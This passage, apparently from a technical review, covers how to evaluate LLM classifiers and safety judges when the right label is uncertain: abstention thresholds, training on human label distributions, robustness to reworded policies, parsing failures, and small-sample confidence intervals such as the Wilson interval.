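Asking the four recent models to list the evidence for and against each claim before giving a verdict also had mixed results. The share of conflicting claims on which GPT-5.6 Terra took a side fell from 29.3% to 18.0%, but the model became more likely to answer "conflicting" in general, and its rate of false "conflicting" labels rose from 9% to 20%. For gpt-oss-120b, the share fell from 48.3% to 38.9% with no increase in false "conflicting" labels. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 30.2% to 22.1%, with a small and uncertain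 increase in false "conflicting" labels, and Mistral Small 4 did not clearly improve.

### Why high confidence can accompany conflicting evidence

The confidence threshold in the table is a form of reject option, which allows a classifier to withhold its answer. Xu traces the idea to C. K. Chow's work on character recognition in 1957. Suppose a wrong label costs 1, a correct label costs nothing, and sending the case to a person costs $c$. If the most likely label has probability $p$, answering has an expected cost of $1 - p$. The classifier should therefore withhold its answer when

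$$p < 1 - c$$

If human review costs a tenth as much as a mistake, the classifier should answer only when it is at least 90% sure.

This rule is sound if $p$ is the probability that the chosen label is correct. For a claim with four possible labels, $p$ has to allow for the chance that the right label is "conflicting". A model's stated confidence may instead reflect how strongly the evidence favours one side over the other. If nine good studies refute a claim and one supports it, a judge could be very sure that "refutes" is a better answer than "supports", even though the evidence conflicts. The panel's confidence of 0.96 that face masks don't cause hypoxia may be an example.

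On one-sided claims, the panel's stated confidence was fairly accurate, differing from its success rate by about 7 percentage points on average. But its confidence averaged 0.90 when it wrongly took a side on conflicting claims and 0.93 when it correctly took a side on one-sided ones. Xu concludes that no confidence threshold can usefully separate these wrong verdicts from the correct ones. That conclusion is a little too strong, since a threshold of 0.90 did about as well as the other remedies. On VitaminC-Mixed, raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 reduced one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims from 26% to 6%, but it also reduced correct verdicts on one-sided claims from 66% to 41%.

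A threshold is even less useful if the model always reports nearly the same confidence. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven small models 524 trivia questions and had them state their confidence from 0 to 100. On average, the models reported a confidence of 95 or more for 91.7% of their answers. Two models never reported less than 50, although many of their answers were wrong.

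Cacioli also tried a ten-point verbal scale from "no chance" to "almost certain". This made matters worse because the prompt disrupted the question-answering itself, and five of the seven models got fewer than 5% of the answers right. The probabilities of the answer tokens barely predicted the models' stated confidence, so an operator shouldn't treat the two as interchangeable.

These results come from trivia questions, one simple prompt for each scale, and models that always chose the most likely next token. They don't show how such models behave on conflicting evidence. Cacioli also cites research that found more graded confidence in a larger model, Gemma 3 27B. But anyone who plans to use a small model's stated confidence as a filter should first check that it varies.

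### Training on the spread of human labels

In most training data, each text has only one label, even if the annotators disagreed. A model trained on it cannot learn that, for example, 45 out of 100 people chose a different label. In *SHALA-LLM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to predict the distribution of human labels. Their main test used ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

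The training starts by turning the human labels into shares. For one pair, 45% of people chose "entailment", 17% chose "neutral" and 38% chose "contradiction". The model receives the pair and writes four answers, each giving a probability for every label. A formula then measures how far each answer $\hat{p}$ is from the human shares $p$:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\sum_c p_c \log_2 \frac{p_c}{m_c} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_c \hat{p}_c \log_2 \frac{\hat{p}_c}{m_c}}, \qquad m_c = \frac{p_c + \hat{p}_c}{2}$$

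This is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Before training, the model gave "contradiction" a probability of 100% on this pair, a distance of about 0.64 from the human shares. After training, it gave the three labels 20%, 50% and 30%, which reduced the distance to about 0.32. However, it gave the highest probability to "neutral", the label that people chose least.

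Each answer earns a reward:

$$r = H(p)\,(1 - D)$$

The weight $H(p)$ measures how much people disagreed, from 0 if they were unanimous to 1 if they split evenly between all the labels. It is about 0.94 for this pair. The training method then compares the four rewards with each other:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r) + \varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Answers with a positive $A$ become more likely and those with a negative $A$ become less likely. As this repeats over the training pairs, the model gradually moves towards the human shares.

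Wu and colleagues intended the weight $H(p)$ to give ambiguous texts more influence, but their formula for $A$ should nearly cancel this effect. All four answers about a text have the same weight, so halving it halves both each reward's distance from the mean and the standard deviation, which leaves $A$ almost unchanged. The weight matters mainly when people are unanimous about a text, because every reward is then 0 and the model learns nothing from that text.

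| Result on ChaosNLI | No training | Trained on majority label | Trained on human shares, no weight | Human shares with weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from human shares | 0.375 | 0.477 | 0.192 | 0.181 |
| Accuracy against majority label | 60.3% | 69.9% | 73.6% | 76.8% |

Training the model on the share of people who chose each label brought its probabilities much closer to those shares and also made it better at choosing the most popular label. Training on the majority label also improved accuracy, but left the probabilities further from the human shares than before training.

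The comparison exaggerates the case against majority labels. In the version that used them, the reward was the probability the model gave to the majority label, so the model always scored highest by giving that label 100%, even on a text that split people 51 to 49. A reward that penalised misplaced certainty might have worked better with the same labels.

The extra gain from the weight may well be due to chance. The difference in accuracy is about 20 of some 620 test pairs, and Wu and colleagues trained each version only once. All the results come from one model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. In their own comparison with earlier methods, a method from 2022 did slightly better than theirs on the half of ChaosNLI that comes from image captions, with a distance of 0.181 against 0.191.

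The benefit was smaller on emotion recognition. On GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments, training on the human shares reduced the distance from 0.542 to 0.465 compared with training on the majority label, but accuracy hardly changed (59.5% and 60.0%). Part of the reason may be that only a few people labelled each comment. If one of five annotators makes a careless mistake, a label's share changes by 20 percentage points, and the model learns to reproduce the mistake as if it were a real disagreement.

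## How robustness is scored when the right label is uncertain

Most tests compare a classifier's label for each text with a single reference label, often the one most annotators chose. This works well for clear texts. For ambiguous ones, the reference label depends partly on which annotators labeled them, so even the best possible classifier loses points.

### Accuracy against a majority label

Suppose that 70% of all informed readers would label "Eat nothing for two days before the weigh-in" safe and 30% would label it unsafe. An evaluator asks three of them and takes the majority. The majority label is "unsafe" if at least two of the three choose it, which has probability

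$$3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3 = 0.216$$

A classifier that always returns the more popular label, "safe", therefore scores only 78.4% on average on texts like this one. No classifier can do better without knowing which annotators the evaluator asked. With five annotators, the highest possible average score rises to 83.7%. If readers split evenly, it is 50% for any odd number of annotators.

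If a test set has 80 clear messages and 20 that divide readers as the fasting message does, the best possible classifier averages 100% on the clear messages and 78.4% on the ambiguous ones. The whole drop comes from the reference labels, but an evaluator might conclude that ambiguity confuses the classifier.

Majority votes remove some noise. Nakamura and colleagues found that the models' agreement with the majority label of the three human coders was 0.08 higher in alpha than their average agreement with the individual coders. Taking a majority vote among the models instead raised alpha by a similar amount (0.07). But the researchers warn that higher agreement doesn't make the labels more accurate, because a vote can also override a defensible minority reading.

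### Comparing probabilities with the spread of human labels

An evaluator can skip the vote and compare the classifier's probabilities with the share of people who chose each label. The Jensen-Shannon distance, which Wu and colleagues used in training, is one way to do this. Xu and Jurgens also mention the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_c p_c \log_2 \frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of people who chose label $c$, and $q_c$ is the classifier's probability for it. A perfect match scores 0. For the fasting message, a classifier that gives "safe" a probability of 0.6 scores 0.03, and one that gives it 0.98 scores 0.83. Both return the label "safe", so accuracy can't distinguish them. A classifier that gives "safe" a probability of exactly 1 gets an infinite score, because it gives zero probability to a label that some people chose. The Jensen-Shannon distance for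 that last classifier is 0.41, which is finite and therefore easier to average over many texts.

These measures need many annotators per text. Three annotators can never split 70 to 30, so a classifier with exactly the right probabilities for the fasting message would still get an average divergence of about 0.30. With 100 annotators, the average would be about 0.01. This extra divergence is the same on average for every classifier, so comparisons between classifiers can still be fair with enough texts, but a single score is hard to interpret.

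The measures also need probabilities from the classifier. If only its labels are available, the evaluator can run the prompt many times with random sampling and use the share of runs that return each label as its probability. How well this works depends on the model. Nakamura and colleagues ran seven models ten times on every text. GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 41% of the texts that divided the human coders and 11% of the others. Gemma 3 27B did so on only 2% and 1%, so repeated runs would make it look certain about almost every text.

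### Letting raters mark every defensible label

Even an exact 70–30 split can fail to show which labels raters find reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking each rater for a response set, which contains every label the rater finds reasonable. For the fasting message, a rater could mark "safe", "unsafe" or both.

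They describe forced-choice labels as the product of three things:

$$O = F(E\,\theta)$$

The list $\theta$ gives the share of raters who would mark each response set if they worked carefully. $E$ accounts for raters' mistakes, and $F$ describes how raters pick one label when they find several reasonable. Combining these gives $O$, the share of raters who choose each label.

Groups of readers with different opinions can produce the same $O$. In one group, 70% accept only "safe" and 30% accept only "unsafe". In another, 40% accept only "safe" and 60% accept both labels and pick one at random. Ignoring slips, both groups choose "safe" 70% of the time, because in the second group $0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.7$.

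The difference matters if a platform hides every message that at least half of its readers could reasonably call unsafe. It should leave the message up for the first group, where 30% accept "unsafe", and hide it for the second, where 60% do. Suppose the second group rates all 100 messages, and a judge reproduces its forced-choice shares perfectly. The judge gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.3 on the 20 ambiguous messages, so a platform that hides messages at 0.5 or above would leave all 20 up. The platform's decisions would match the readers' response sets on only 80% of the messages, a rate Guerdan and colleagues call decision consistency. The platform would also underestimate the share of messages to hide by 20 percentage points.

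Guerdan and colleagues tested this problem by having five commercial language models judge toxicity in the Civil Comments dataset. The usual validation method selected a judge that performed as much as 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable labels. They attribute the gap to differences in how people and judges choose when more than one label seems reasonable. The 34% is the largest gap they report and comes from one dataset, so it doesn't show how often the usual method selects a much worse judge.

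Most existing test sets contain only forced choices. To use this method on them, an evaluator has to assume how often a rater who chose "safe" would also have accepted "unsafe". It is better to collect response sets from the start, or to add a label for "both are reasonable". But raters may mark too many labels if asked what is defensible, as crowdworkers did when they accepted almost half of Liu and colleagues' decoy readings.

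### Reporting a range

Sometimes the aim is to estimate a total, such as the share of messages that are unsafe. Nakamura and colleagues propose ambiguity-aware bounds, which leave the ambiguous texts unlabelled and calculate the lowest and highest total they allow:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (1 - A_i)\,\hat{Y}_i \;\le\; \text{positive share} \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[(1 - A_i)\,\hat{Y}_i + A_i\right]$$

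$A_i$ is 1 if text $i$ is ambiguous and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{Y}_i$ is 1 if its label is positive. If 20 of 100 messages are ambiguous and 40 of the 80 clear ones are unsafe, the unsafe share of all 100 is between 40% and 60%.

Accuracy can have a range too. Guerdan and colleagues' 2024 framework provides tools for calculating performance intervals when the evaluator has only partial information about which items lack a single right answer. In the simplest case, if 20 of 100 messages are ambiguous and a classifier is right on 76 of the 80 clear ones, its accuracy is between 76% and 96%, depending on how the evaluator labels the ambiguous messages.

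Reading every text to find the ambiguous ones would take a lot of work. Nakamura and colleagues therefore estimate the share of ambiguous texts from how often models disagree, then correct that estimate using a random sample that people have read. Suppose the models disagree on 150 of 1,000 texts, or 15%. Reviewers read 100 of the texts, chosen at random, and find 20 ambiguous ones, while the models disagreed on only 14 of those 100. The models' estimate is therefore too low by about 6 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 21%. Reviewers should call a text ambiguous when in doubt, because a false alarm only widens the range, while a missed text can make it too narrow.

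Nakamura and colleagues applied the method to a 2022 study of which countries present climate change as a security issue at the United Nations. They judged 24 of 200 randomly chosen speech passages ambiguous. In one, the speaker called climate change a threat to humanity's survival but didn't mention the Security Council, whose involvement was part of the definition. Two standard methods gave fairly precise estimates of how groups of countries differed, but when the ambiguous passages could take either label, even the direction of a difference could change.

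That result is a worst case. The method reaches the ends of the range by labeling ambiguous passages one way for some countries and the opposite way for others. A person applying a single rule would probably be more consistent. The extremes are more realistic for a simple proportion, such as the share of messages labeled unsafe, because a strict reader might well call all 20 ambiguous messages unsafe.

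### Testing safety judges with reworded policies

An evaluator can measure how stable a classifier's labels are without knowing the right label, but has to decide which label changes count as errors. Weng and colleagues addressed this for judges that read records of AI agents at work and label them "safe" or "unsafe" under a written policy. They kept each record fixed and changed the policy.

A language model produced three kinds of rewrite meant to preserve the policy's meaning. Some restructured sentences, some replaced words with equivalents ("must not" became "is prohibited from"), and others moved exceptions from individual clauses to a section at the front. Three annotators then compared each rewrite with the original on six points, including how strict the rules were and what they covered. A rewrite passed only if all three annotators found no difference on any point.

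To measure jitter, Weng and colleagues ran each original prompt three times and took the share of pairs of runs that disagreed. They subtracted it from the flip rate after a rewrite:

$$\text{excess flips} = P_{\text{flip}} - P_{\text{jitter}}$$

GPT-5.4-mini flipped 7% to 9% of its verdicts after each equivalent rewrite. That looks bad, but it is close to the model's jitter of 6.8%.

A judge that ignored the policy would pass this test perfectly. Weng and colleagues therefore also ran the opposite check, replacing a strict policy with a lenient one, for example changing "any violation" to "clear and significant violations". A good judge should then change many verdicts from "unsafe" to "safe" and almost none the other way.

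| Judge | Jitter | Excess flips, all equivalent rewrites | Excess flips, exceptions moved | Flips, strict to lenient | Share of flips on clear records after equivalent rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% | 29% |
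| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% | 31% |

Weng and colleagues report that equivalent rewrites flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond jitter, the figure for DeepSeek when the exceptions were moved. But their results include a higher figure, 10.4% for Gemini after sentence restructuring.

The paper seems to overstate its case when it concludes that judges respond with comparable strength to meaningful and meaningless changes and can't tell them apart. Every judge flipped at least three times as many verdicts when the policy became lenient as after any equivalent rewrite, and 515 of the 516 strict-to-lenient flips went in the expected direction. Still, just moving an exception to the top of a policy can change one verdict in eleven, which a developer wouldn't expect.

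The strict-to-lenient check is also fairly easy to pass. A judge that labelled every record unsafe under the strict policy and safe under the lenient one would get a perfect score for direction. DeepSeek flipped 141 of 200 records. If half of the 200 were ambiguous, as in the study's main sample, at least 41 of its flips were on records that the human annotators labelled the same way under both standards.

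GPT-5.6 Sol, the only large model in the test, showed no excess flips, but the scoring may slightly understate its sensitivity to wording. Jitter compares one run with another, whereas Weng and colleagues use the majority verdict of three runs as the reference for each record, and a majority varies less than a single run. If a judge calls a record safe in 90% of runs, two runs disagree 18% of the time, but a new run disagrees with a three-run majority only 12% of the time. If they counted flips against that majority, a rewrite that had no effect on the judge would produce a negative excess. Other judges with high jitter, such as GPT-5.4-mini, may also be a little more sensitive to wording than the table shows.

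### Which flips count as failures

Instability is more acceptable on ambiguous records than on clear ones, so Weng and colleagues split the flips by whether strict and lenient human labels agreed on the record. They call a flip unreasonable if it follows an equivalent rewrite of a clear record, meaning one where the labels agreed. Between 18% and 43% of the four smaller judges' flips were unreasonable. They treat these figures as upper bounds because one of the rewrites, moving an exception, might change which duty seems most important. Without that rewrite, the range is 15.1% to 34.4%.

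These shares need to be compared with what chance would produce. Each record was rewritten five times, with three equivalent rewrites and two that deliberately changed the emphasis (for example, from "must not" to "should avoid"). If half the records are clear and flips occur at random, $\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{3}{5}$, or 30%, of the flips will be "unreasonable". GPT-5.6 Sol's 31% is therefore about what random flipping would produce. This suggests that the judge's flips aren't concentrated on ambiguous records, but it isn't evidence that its verdicts depend on the policy's wording. DeepSeek's 43% is worse than chance, and GPT-5.4-mini's 18% is better.

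The excess flip rate on clear records is stronger evidence because it accounts for jitter. It was significantly above zero for each of the four smaller judges, ranging from 2.7% to 6.5%. Ambiguity therefore can't explain all the sensitivity to wording.

A flip can also correct a mistake. Weng and colleagues describe a record in which an agent correctly refuses a clearly illegal request. The judge called it unsafe in every run under the original policy and safe after the policy's exceptions were moved. They present this as a measurement failure. The judge was unstable, but its second verdict appears to be right.

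The study combines its measures into a Policy Invariance Score:

$$\text{PIS} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - 5\,(0.4\,\Delta + 0.3\,(1 - R) + 0.3\,U)\right)$$

$\Delta$ is the excess flip rate (or 0 if it is negative), $R$ is the share of strict-to-lenient flips in the expected direction, and $U$ is the share of unreasonable flips. GPT-5.4-mini scores 0.70, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.54, Claude Haiku 0.47 and DeepSeek 0.28.

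Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the weights reflect their own view of how serious each failure is, and they recommend publishing the three parts alongside the score. They chose the factor of 5 so that the worst result would be about 0.03. Their remark that judges differ by a factor of more than 20 therefore means very little.

The bigger problem is that $U$ measures where flips happen but not how many there are. A judge that flipped once in 1,000 verdicts, on a clear record after an equivalent rewrite, would have a $U$ of 1 and a score of 0. GPT-5.6 Sol's entire deduction comes from $U$, which is why it ranks below GPT-5.4-mini despite having fewer excess flips.

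The ranking also depends on the policy. Of the four smaller judges, GPT-5.4-mini had the fewest excess flips under the first policy and the most under a second. Weng and colleagues advise reporting results for the policy in use. They haven't tested policies with hundreds of clauses.

### Flips that cancel out

A classifier can change many of its labels without any change in accuracy. If there are only two labels, every flip turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. As *TIVS* (2026), a study of models that read images, sets out,

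$$\text{change in correct answers} = \text{gains} - \text{losses}, \qquad \text{flips} = \text{gains} + \text{losses}$$

Suppose rewording a policy corrects 24 of a judge's 300 verdicts and makes 24 others wrong. Accuracy stays the same, but 16% of the verdicts have changed. If those verdicts decide which agents can be deployed, the 24 corrections don't help the people affected by the 24 new mistakes.

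With more than two labels, a flip can also replace one wrong label with another. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano both changed about 19.5% of their labels after the same kind of prompt change, but accuracy fell by 6 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and 8 for GPT-4.1-Nano.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, looked for hidden flips by placing about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before test questions. They ran each question 20 times with the made-up words and 20 times without, then calculated the change $\Delta_i$ in the share of correct answers. Their instability measure ignores the direction of the change:

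$$\text{instability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |\Delta_i|$$

GPT-4.1's average accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, but its accuracy on individual questions moved by 4.3 percentage points on average. On the worst-affected tenth of questions, it fell by 19.7 points. The worst result was for Mistral Large 3 on GPQA, a science test, where average accuracy fell by 3.0 points but accuracy on the worst-affected tenth fell by 53.2 points.

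Random variation alone would make some questions look affected, especially if one picks out the worst tenth afterwards. Zhang and colleagues estimated this effect by comparing the runs that lacked the made-up words with each other, and subtracted it from the figures above. They describe this as a correction for average noise, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the overall pattern.

The affected questions differed between models. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Weng and colleagues similarly found that different judges flipped on mostly different records. An operator therefore can't use one model to identify another's fragile answers.

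Zhang and colleagues also found no link between a question's ambiguity and how much its results changed. This seems to conflict with Nakamura and colleagues, who found that most models were more sensitive to prompt changes on texts that human coders disagreed on. One possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues used language models to identify ambiguous questions, which models haven't been very good at. Their questions also came from tests where each question is meant to have one right answer, so few may have been ambiguous. The model's own uncertainty modestly predicted larger changes (a correlation of 0.21).

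### Abstentions

The usual way to score a classifier that can decline to answer uses two numbers:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{items answered}}{\text{all items}}, \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{items answered}}$$

Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and, if the confidence is informative, also lowers risk. A risk–coverage curve plots risk at each level of coverage. The risks of two classifiers are comparable only at the same coverage, since a classifier that answers only the easiest 10% of items can have a very low risk. Weng and colleagues note that their test lacks such curves because their judges had to choose "safe" or "unsafe".

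The majority-label ceiling affects these curves too. Suppose a classifier is right on all 80 clear messages and always returns the more popular label on the 20 ambiguous ones. With three annotators per message, its measured risk is about 4.3% at full coverage. If it declines to answer the ambiguous messages, its risk falls to 0 at 80% coverage. The scoring rewards sensible behaviour here, but the lower risk doesn't mean the classifier has avoided any real mistakes.

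Overall coverage doesn't show which messages a classifier declines to label. Out of 100 messages, a classifier that declines 20 clear ones and labels every ambiguous one has the same 80% coverage as a classifier that declines 20 ambiguous ones and labels every clear one. Reporting coverage separately for clear and ambiguous messages would help, as would measuring risk on the clear messages, where the right label is known.

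### Unreadable outputs

An unreadable output is easy to mistake for an abstention. Weng and colleagues asked for verdicts in a structured format, which Gemini often failed to follow. The 245 records with readable original runs had 735 verdicts after equivalent rewrites, and 153 of those verdicts were unreadable. Excluding them gives an excess flip rate of 7.6%. Counting them as flips raises the rate to 26.6% and lowers Gemini's Policy Invariance Score from 0.41 to 0.03.

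The lower figure assumes that the unreadable verdicts would have flipped as often as the readable ones. If none of them had flipped, the excess would be even lower, at about 5.8%. The range leaves out another 55 records because their original runs couldn't be read.

An operator could count unreadable outputs as failures, since they provide no verdict. But this failure differs from a changed verdict and may be easier to fix. Weng and colleagues did not use the providers' tools for enforcing an output format, because not all providers support them equally. Reporting the share of unreadable outputs separately from the flip rate among readable ones would be clearer.

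Measured accuracy can also be too low because the scoring program misreads the outputs. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested five small models on multiple-choice questions with a program that treated the first character of the output as the answer. When the prompt asked for reasoning first, average accuracy fell from 79.6% to 14.2%, because the first character usually belonged to a word such as "Let" or "The". Searching the same outputs for the final answer raised accuracy to 75.5%.

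In *FLARE*, Madhavan, Antonie and Scott (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo sort 900 texts containing election misinformation into six types of manipulation, six times with each prompt. They counted a text as "Inconclusive" if none of the six runs returned a valid label in the right format, so the term does not necessarily mean that the model was unsure. There were 13 inconclusive texts with a plain prompt and 476 when the prompt included two examples of each type. They attribute 337 of the 476 to parsing errors.

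The label was therefore mostly a result of how the researchers processed the outputs. For example, the model might return "Classification: Conspiracy" when the required format didn't include "Classification:". But some of the "parsing errors" look like sensible answers. For a text praising innovation in Tennessee, the model answered in different runs that no manipulation was present or that the labels didn't apply. None of the six permitted labels allowed the model to abstain, so the program rejected these answers along with the badly formatted labels.

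Madhavan and colleagues also give an example that conflicts with their own rule, in which a text was classified as "Inconclusive" even though five of its six labels were correct. Their counts are therefore a poor measure of how often the model was uncertain, and they come from one older model. Evaluators who want to measure uncertainty should give the model an explicit label for it and count unreadable outputs separately.

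## Why a small sample gives an inconclusive verdict

After scoring every output, an evaluator still has to decide whether the classifier is good enough. The score comes from a sample of texts, but the evaluator wants to know how the classifier would do on all texts of that kind. In a small sample, a good classifier and a bad one can easily get the same score.

### Chance in a 20-item test

Suppose an evaluator wants a classifier to be right on at least 90% of ambiguous texts and tests it on 20 of them. A label counts as correct if informed readers would find it defensible. (The calculations below treat the scoring as certain, though uncertain labels are a further source of error.)

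The classifier's true accuracy, $p$, is the share of all such texts that it would get right. If the test items are a random sample, the chance of exactly $k$ correct answers out of $n$ comes from the binomial distribution:

$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k}\,p^k\,(1-p)^{n-k}$$

The first term is the number of ways to choose which $k$ items are right, which is 190 for 18 out of 20. A classifier with a true accuracy of 95% therefore scores 18 with probability $190 \times 0.95^{18} \times 0.05^2$, or 18.9%. A classifier with a true accuracy of 80% gets the same score 13.7% of the time, so a score of 18 (90%) does little to distinguish the two classifiers.

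The usual measure of this chance variation is the standard error:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a classifier's true accuracy is 90%, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 6.7 percentage points with 20 items and 3.4 points with 80. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

If the evaluator ignored chance and passed every classifier that scored at least 90%, a classifier with a true accuracy of 85% would pass about 40% of the time. One with a true accuracy of 95% would fail about 8% of the time.

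### The Wilson interval and the three-way rule

A confidence interval gives a range for the true accuracy instead of a single score. If many samples were drawn and a 95% interval computed from each, 95% of the intervals should contain the true accuracy.

The Wilson interval contains every true accuracy $p$ that is compatible with the observed score $\hat{p}$, in the sense that the two differ by no more than $z$ standard errors:

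$$|\hat{p} - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a 95% interval, $z$ is 1.96. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in $p$, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval. With $k$ correct answers, so that $\hat{p} = k/n$, they are:

$$\frac{k + \frac{z^2}{2} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4}}}{n + z^2}$$

For 18 out of 20, this works out to $(19.92 \pm 3.26)/23.84$, or 69.9% to 97.2%.

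Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, turns such an interval into one of three verdicts. If $L$ and $U$ are its lower and upper ends and $\theta$ is the pass threshold, then

$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{pass} & \text{if } L \ge \theta \\ \text{fail} & \text{if } U < \theta \\ \text{inconclusive} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Bhardwaj developed the rule for AI agents, which may behave differently each time they run, but it works for any score that is a share of successes. The table applies the rule to the 20-item test with a threshold of 90%. The last three columns give the chance that classifiers with different true accuracies would get each score.

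| Correct out of 20 | 95% Wilson interval | Verdict | True accuracy 95% | True accuracy 90% | True accuracy 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 83.9–100% | Inconclusive | 35.8% | 12.2% | 1.2% |
| 19 | 76.4–99.1% | Inconclusive | 37.7% | 27.0% | 5.8% |
| 18 | 69.9–97.2% | Inconclusive | 18.9% | 28.5% | 13.7% |
| 17 | 64.0–94.8% | Inconclusive | 6.0% | 19.0% | 20.5% |
| 16 | 58.4–91.9% | Inconclusive | 1.3% | 9.0% | 21.8% |
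| 15 or fewer | 53.1–88.8% for 15 | Fail | 0.3% | 4.3% | 37.0% |

The evaluator could have calculated before running the test that no score would pass, because even a perfect score has a lower limit of 83.9%. A classifier with a true accuracy of 95% gets an inconclusive verdict 99.7% of the time and fails the other 0.3%.

The test is also bad at catching weak classifiers. One with a true accuracy of 80% fails only 37% of the time.

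### How many items a pass requires

For a perfect score, the lower end of the Wilson interval simplifies to $n/(n + z^2)$. This reaches the threshold when

$$n \ge \frac{z^2\,\theta}{1-\theta}$$

For a threshold of 90%, the right-hand side is 34.6, so a classifier needs at least 35 items, all correct, to pass. The minimum is 73 items for a threshold of 95% and 381 for 99%.

Thirty-five items are just enough for a pass, and only if the classifier gets them all right. A classifier with a true accuracy of 95% does that only 17% of the time. With more items, it can make some mistakes and still pass.

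| Items | Fewest correct answers that pass at a 90% threshold | Chance of passing with a true accuracy of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | 0% |
| 35 | 35 | 17% |
| 100 | 96 | 44% |
| 150 | 143 | 52% |
| 240 | 226 | 78% |

A test needs about 240 items to give the classifier a roughly 80% chance of passing. This chance fluctuates slightly as items are added, because the number of mistakes allowed must be a whole number. With 242 items, the classifier can make 15 mistakes instead of 14, and its chance of passing rises to 84%. From 254 items on, the chance stays above 80%.

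The 150 ambiguous records in Weng and colleagues' study of safety judges would thus give this classifier only about an even chance of passing.

A score well above the threshold needs fewer items to pass than one close to it. In an example from Bhardwaj, the threshold is 85% and the score stays at 90% as the test grows. Recomputed with the Wilson formula, the interval is 78.6% to 95.7% with 50 trials, 82.6% to 94.5% with 100, and 85.1% to 93.4% with 200. Only the 200-trial result is a pass, because its whole interval is above 85%.

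This caution makes false passes rare. Bhardwaj puts the chance that a system below the threshold passes at no more than 5%. The chance is usually closer to 2.5%, because a 95% interval can miss the true accuracy on either side, and a false pass happens only when the interval lies above it. For example, a classifier with a true accuracy just under 90% gets 35 out of 35 right about 2.5% of the time.

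### How the choice of interval changes the verdict

Many evaluations use a simpler formula than Wilson's:

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

This is the normal approximation, also called the Wald interval. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. It also uses the observed score in place of the unknown true accuracy to calculate the standard error. If the classifier gets everything right, the standard error is therefore 0, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%.

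The Clopper–Pearson interval is calculated directly from the binomial distribution. Its lower end is the true accuracy at which the observed score or a higher one has a probability of 2.5%. Its upper end is the true accuracy at which the observed score or a lower one has a probability of 2.5%. For a score of 20 out of 20, the lower end is the solution of $p^{20} = 0.025$, which is 83.2%.

A Bayesian interval starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each possible true accuracy before the test. If all accuracies are equally likely at the start, then after $k$ correct answers out of $n$ the probabilities follow a Beta distribution:

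$$p \sim \text{Beta}(1 + k,\; 1 + n - k)$$

The middle 95% of this distribution is called a credible interval. Given the prior, the true accuracy lies inside it with 95% probability. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true accuracy about 95% of the time over many samples, though people often misread it as a credible interval.

| Method | Interval for 18 out of 20 | Interval for 20 out of 20 | Scores that fail at a 90% threshold |
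|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 69.9–97.2% | 83.9–100% | 15 or fewer |
| Clopper–Pearson | 68.3–98.8% | 83.2–100% | 14 or fewer |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 69.6–97.0% | 83.9–99.9% | 15 or fewer |
| Normal approximation | 76.9–103.1% | 100–100% | 13 or fewer |

The first three methods nearly agree, and a perfect score at this sample size does not pass under any of them. Clopper–Pearson requires 36 correct answers out of 36 to pass, compared with 35 for the other two.

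The normal approximation would pass a classifier that got all 20 items right, but it would also pass one that took a one-item test and got that item right. A classifier with a true accuracy just under 90% gets all 20 items right about 12% of the time, so this method would pass it far too often.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how often each kind of interval contains the true value. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%. For each, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They repeated the experiment five times.

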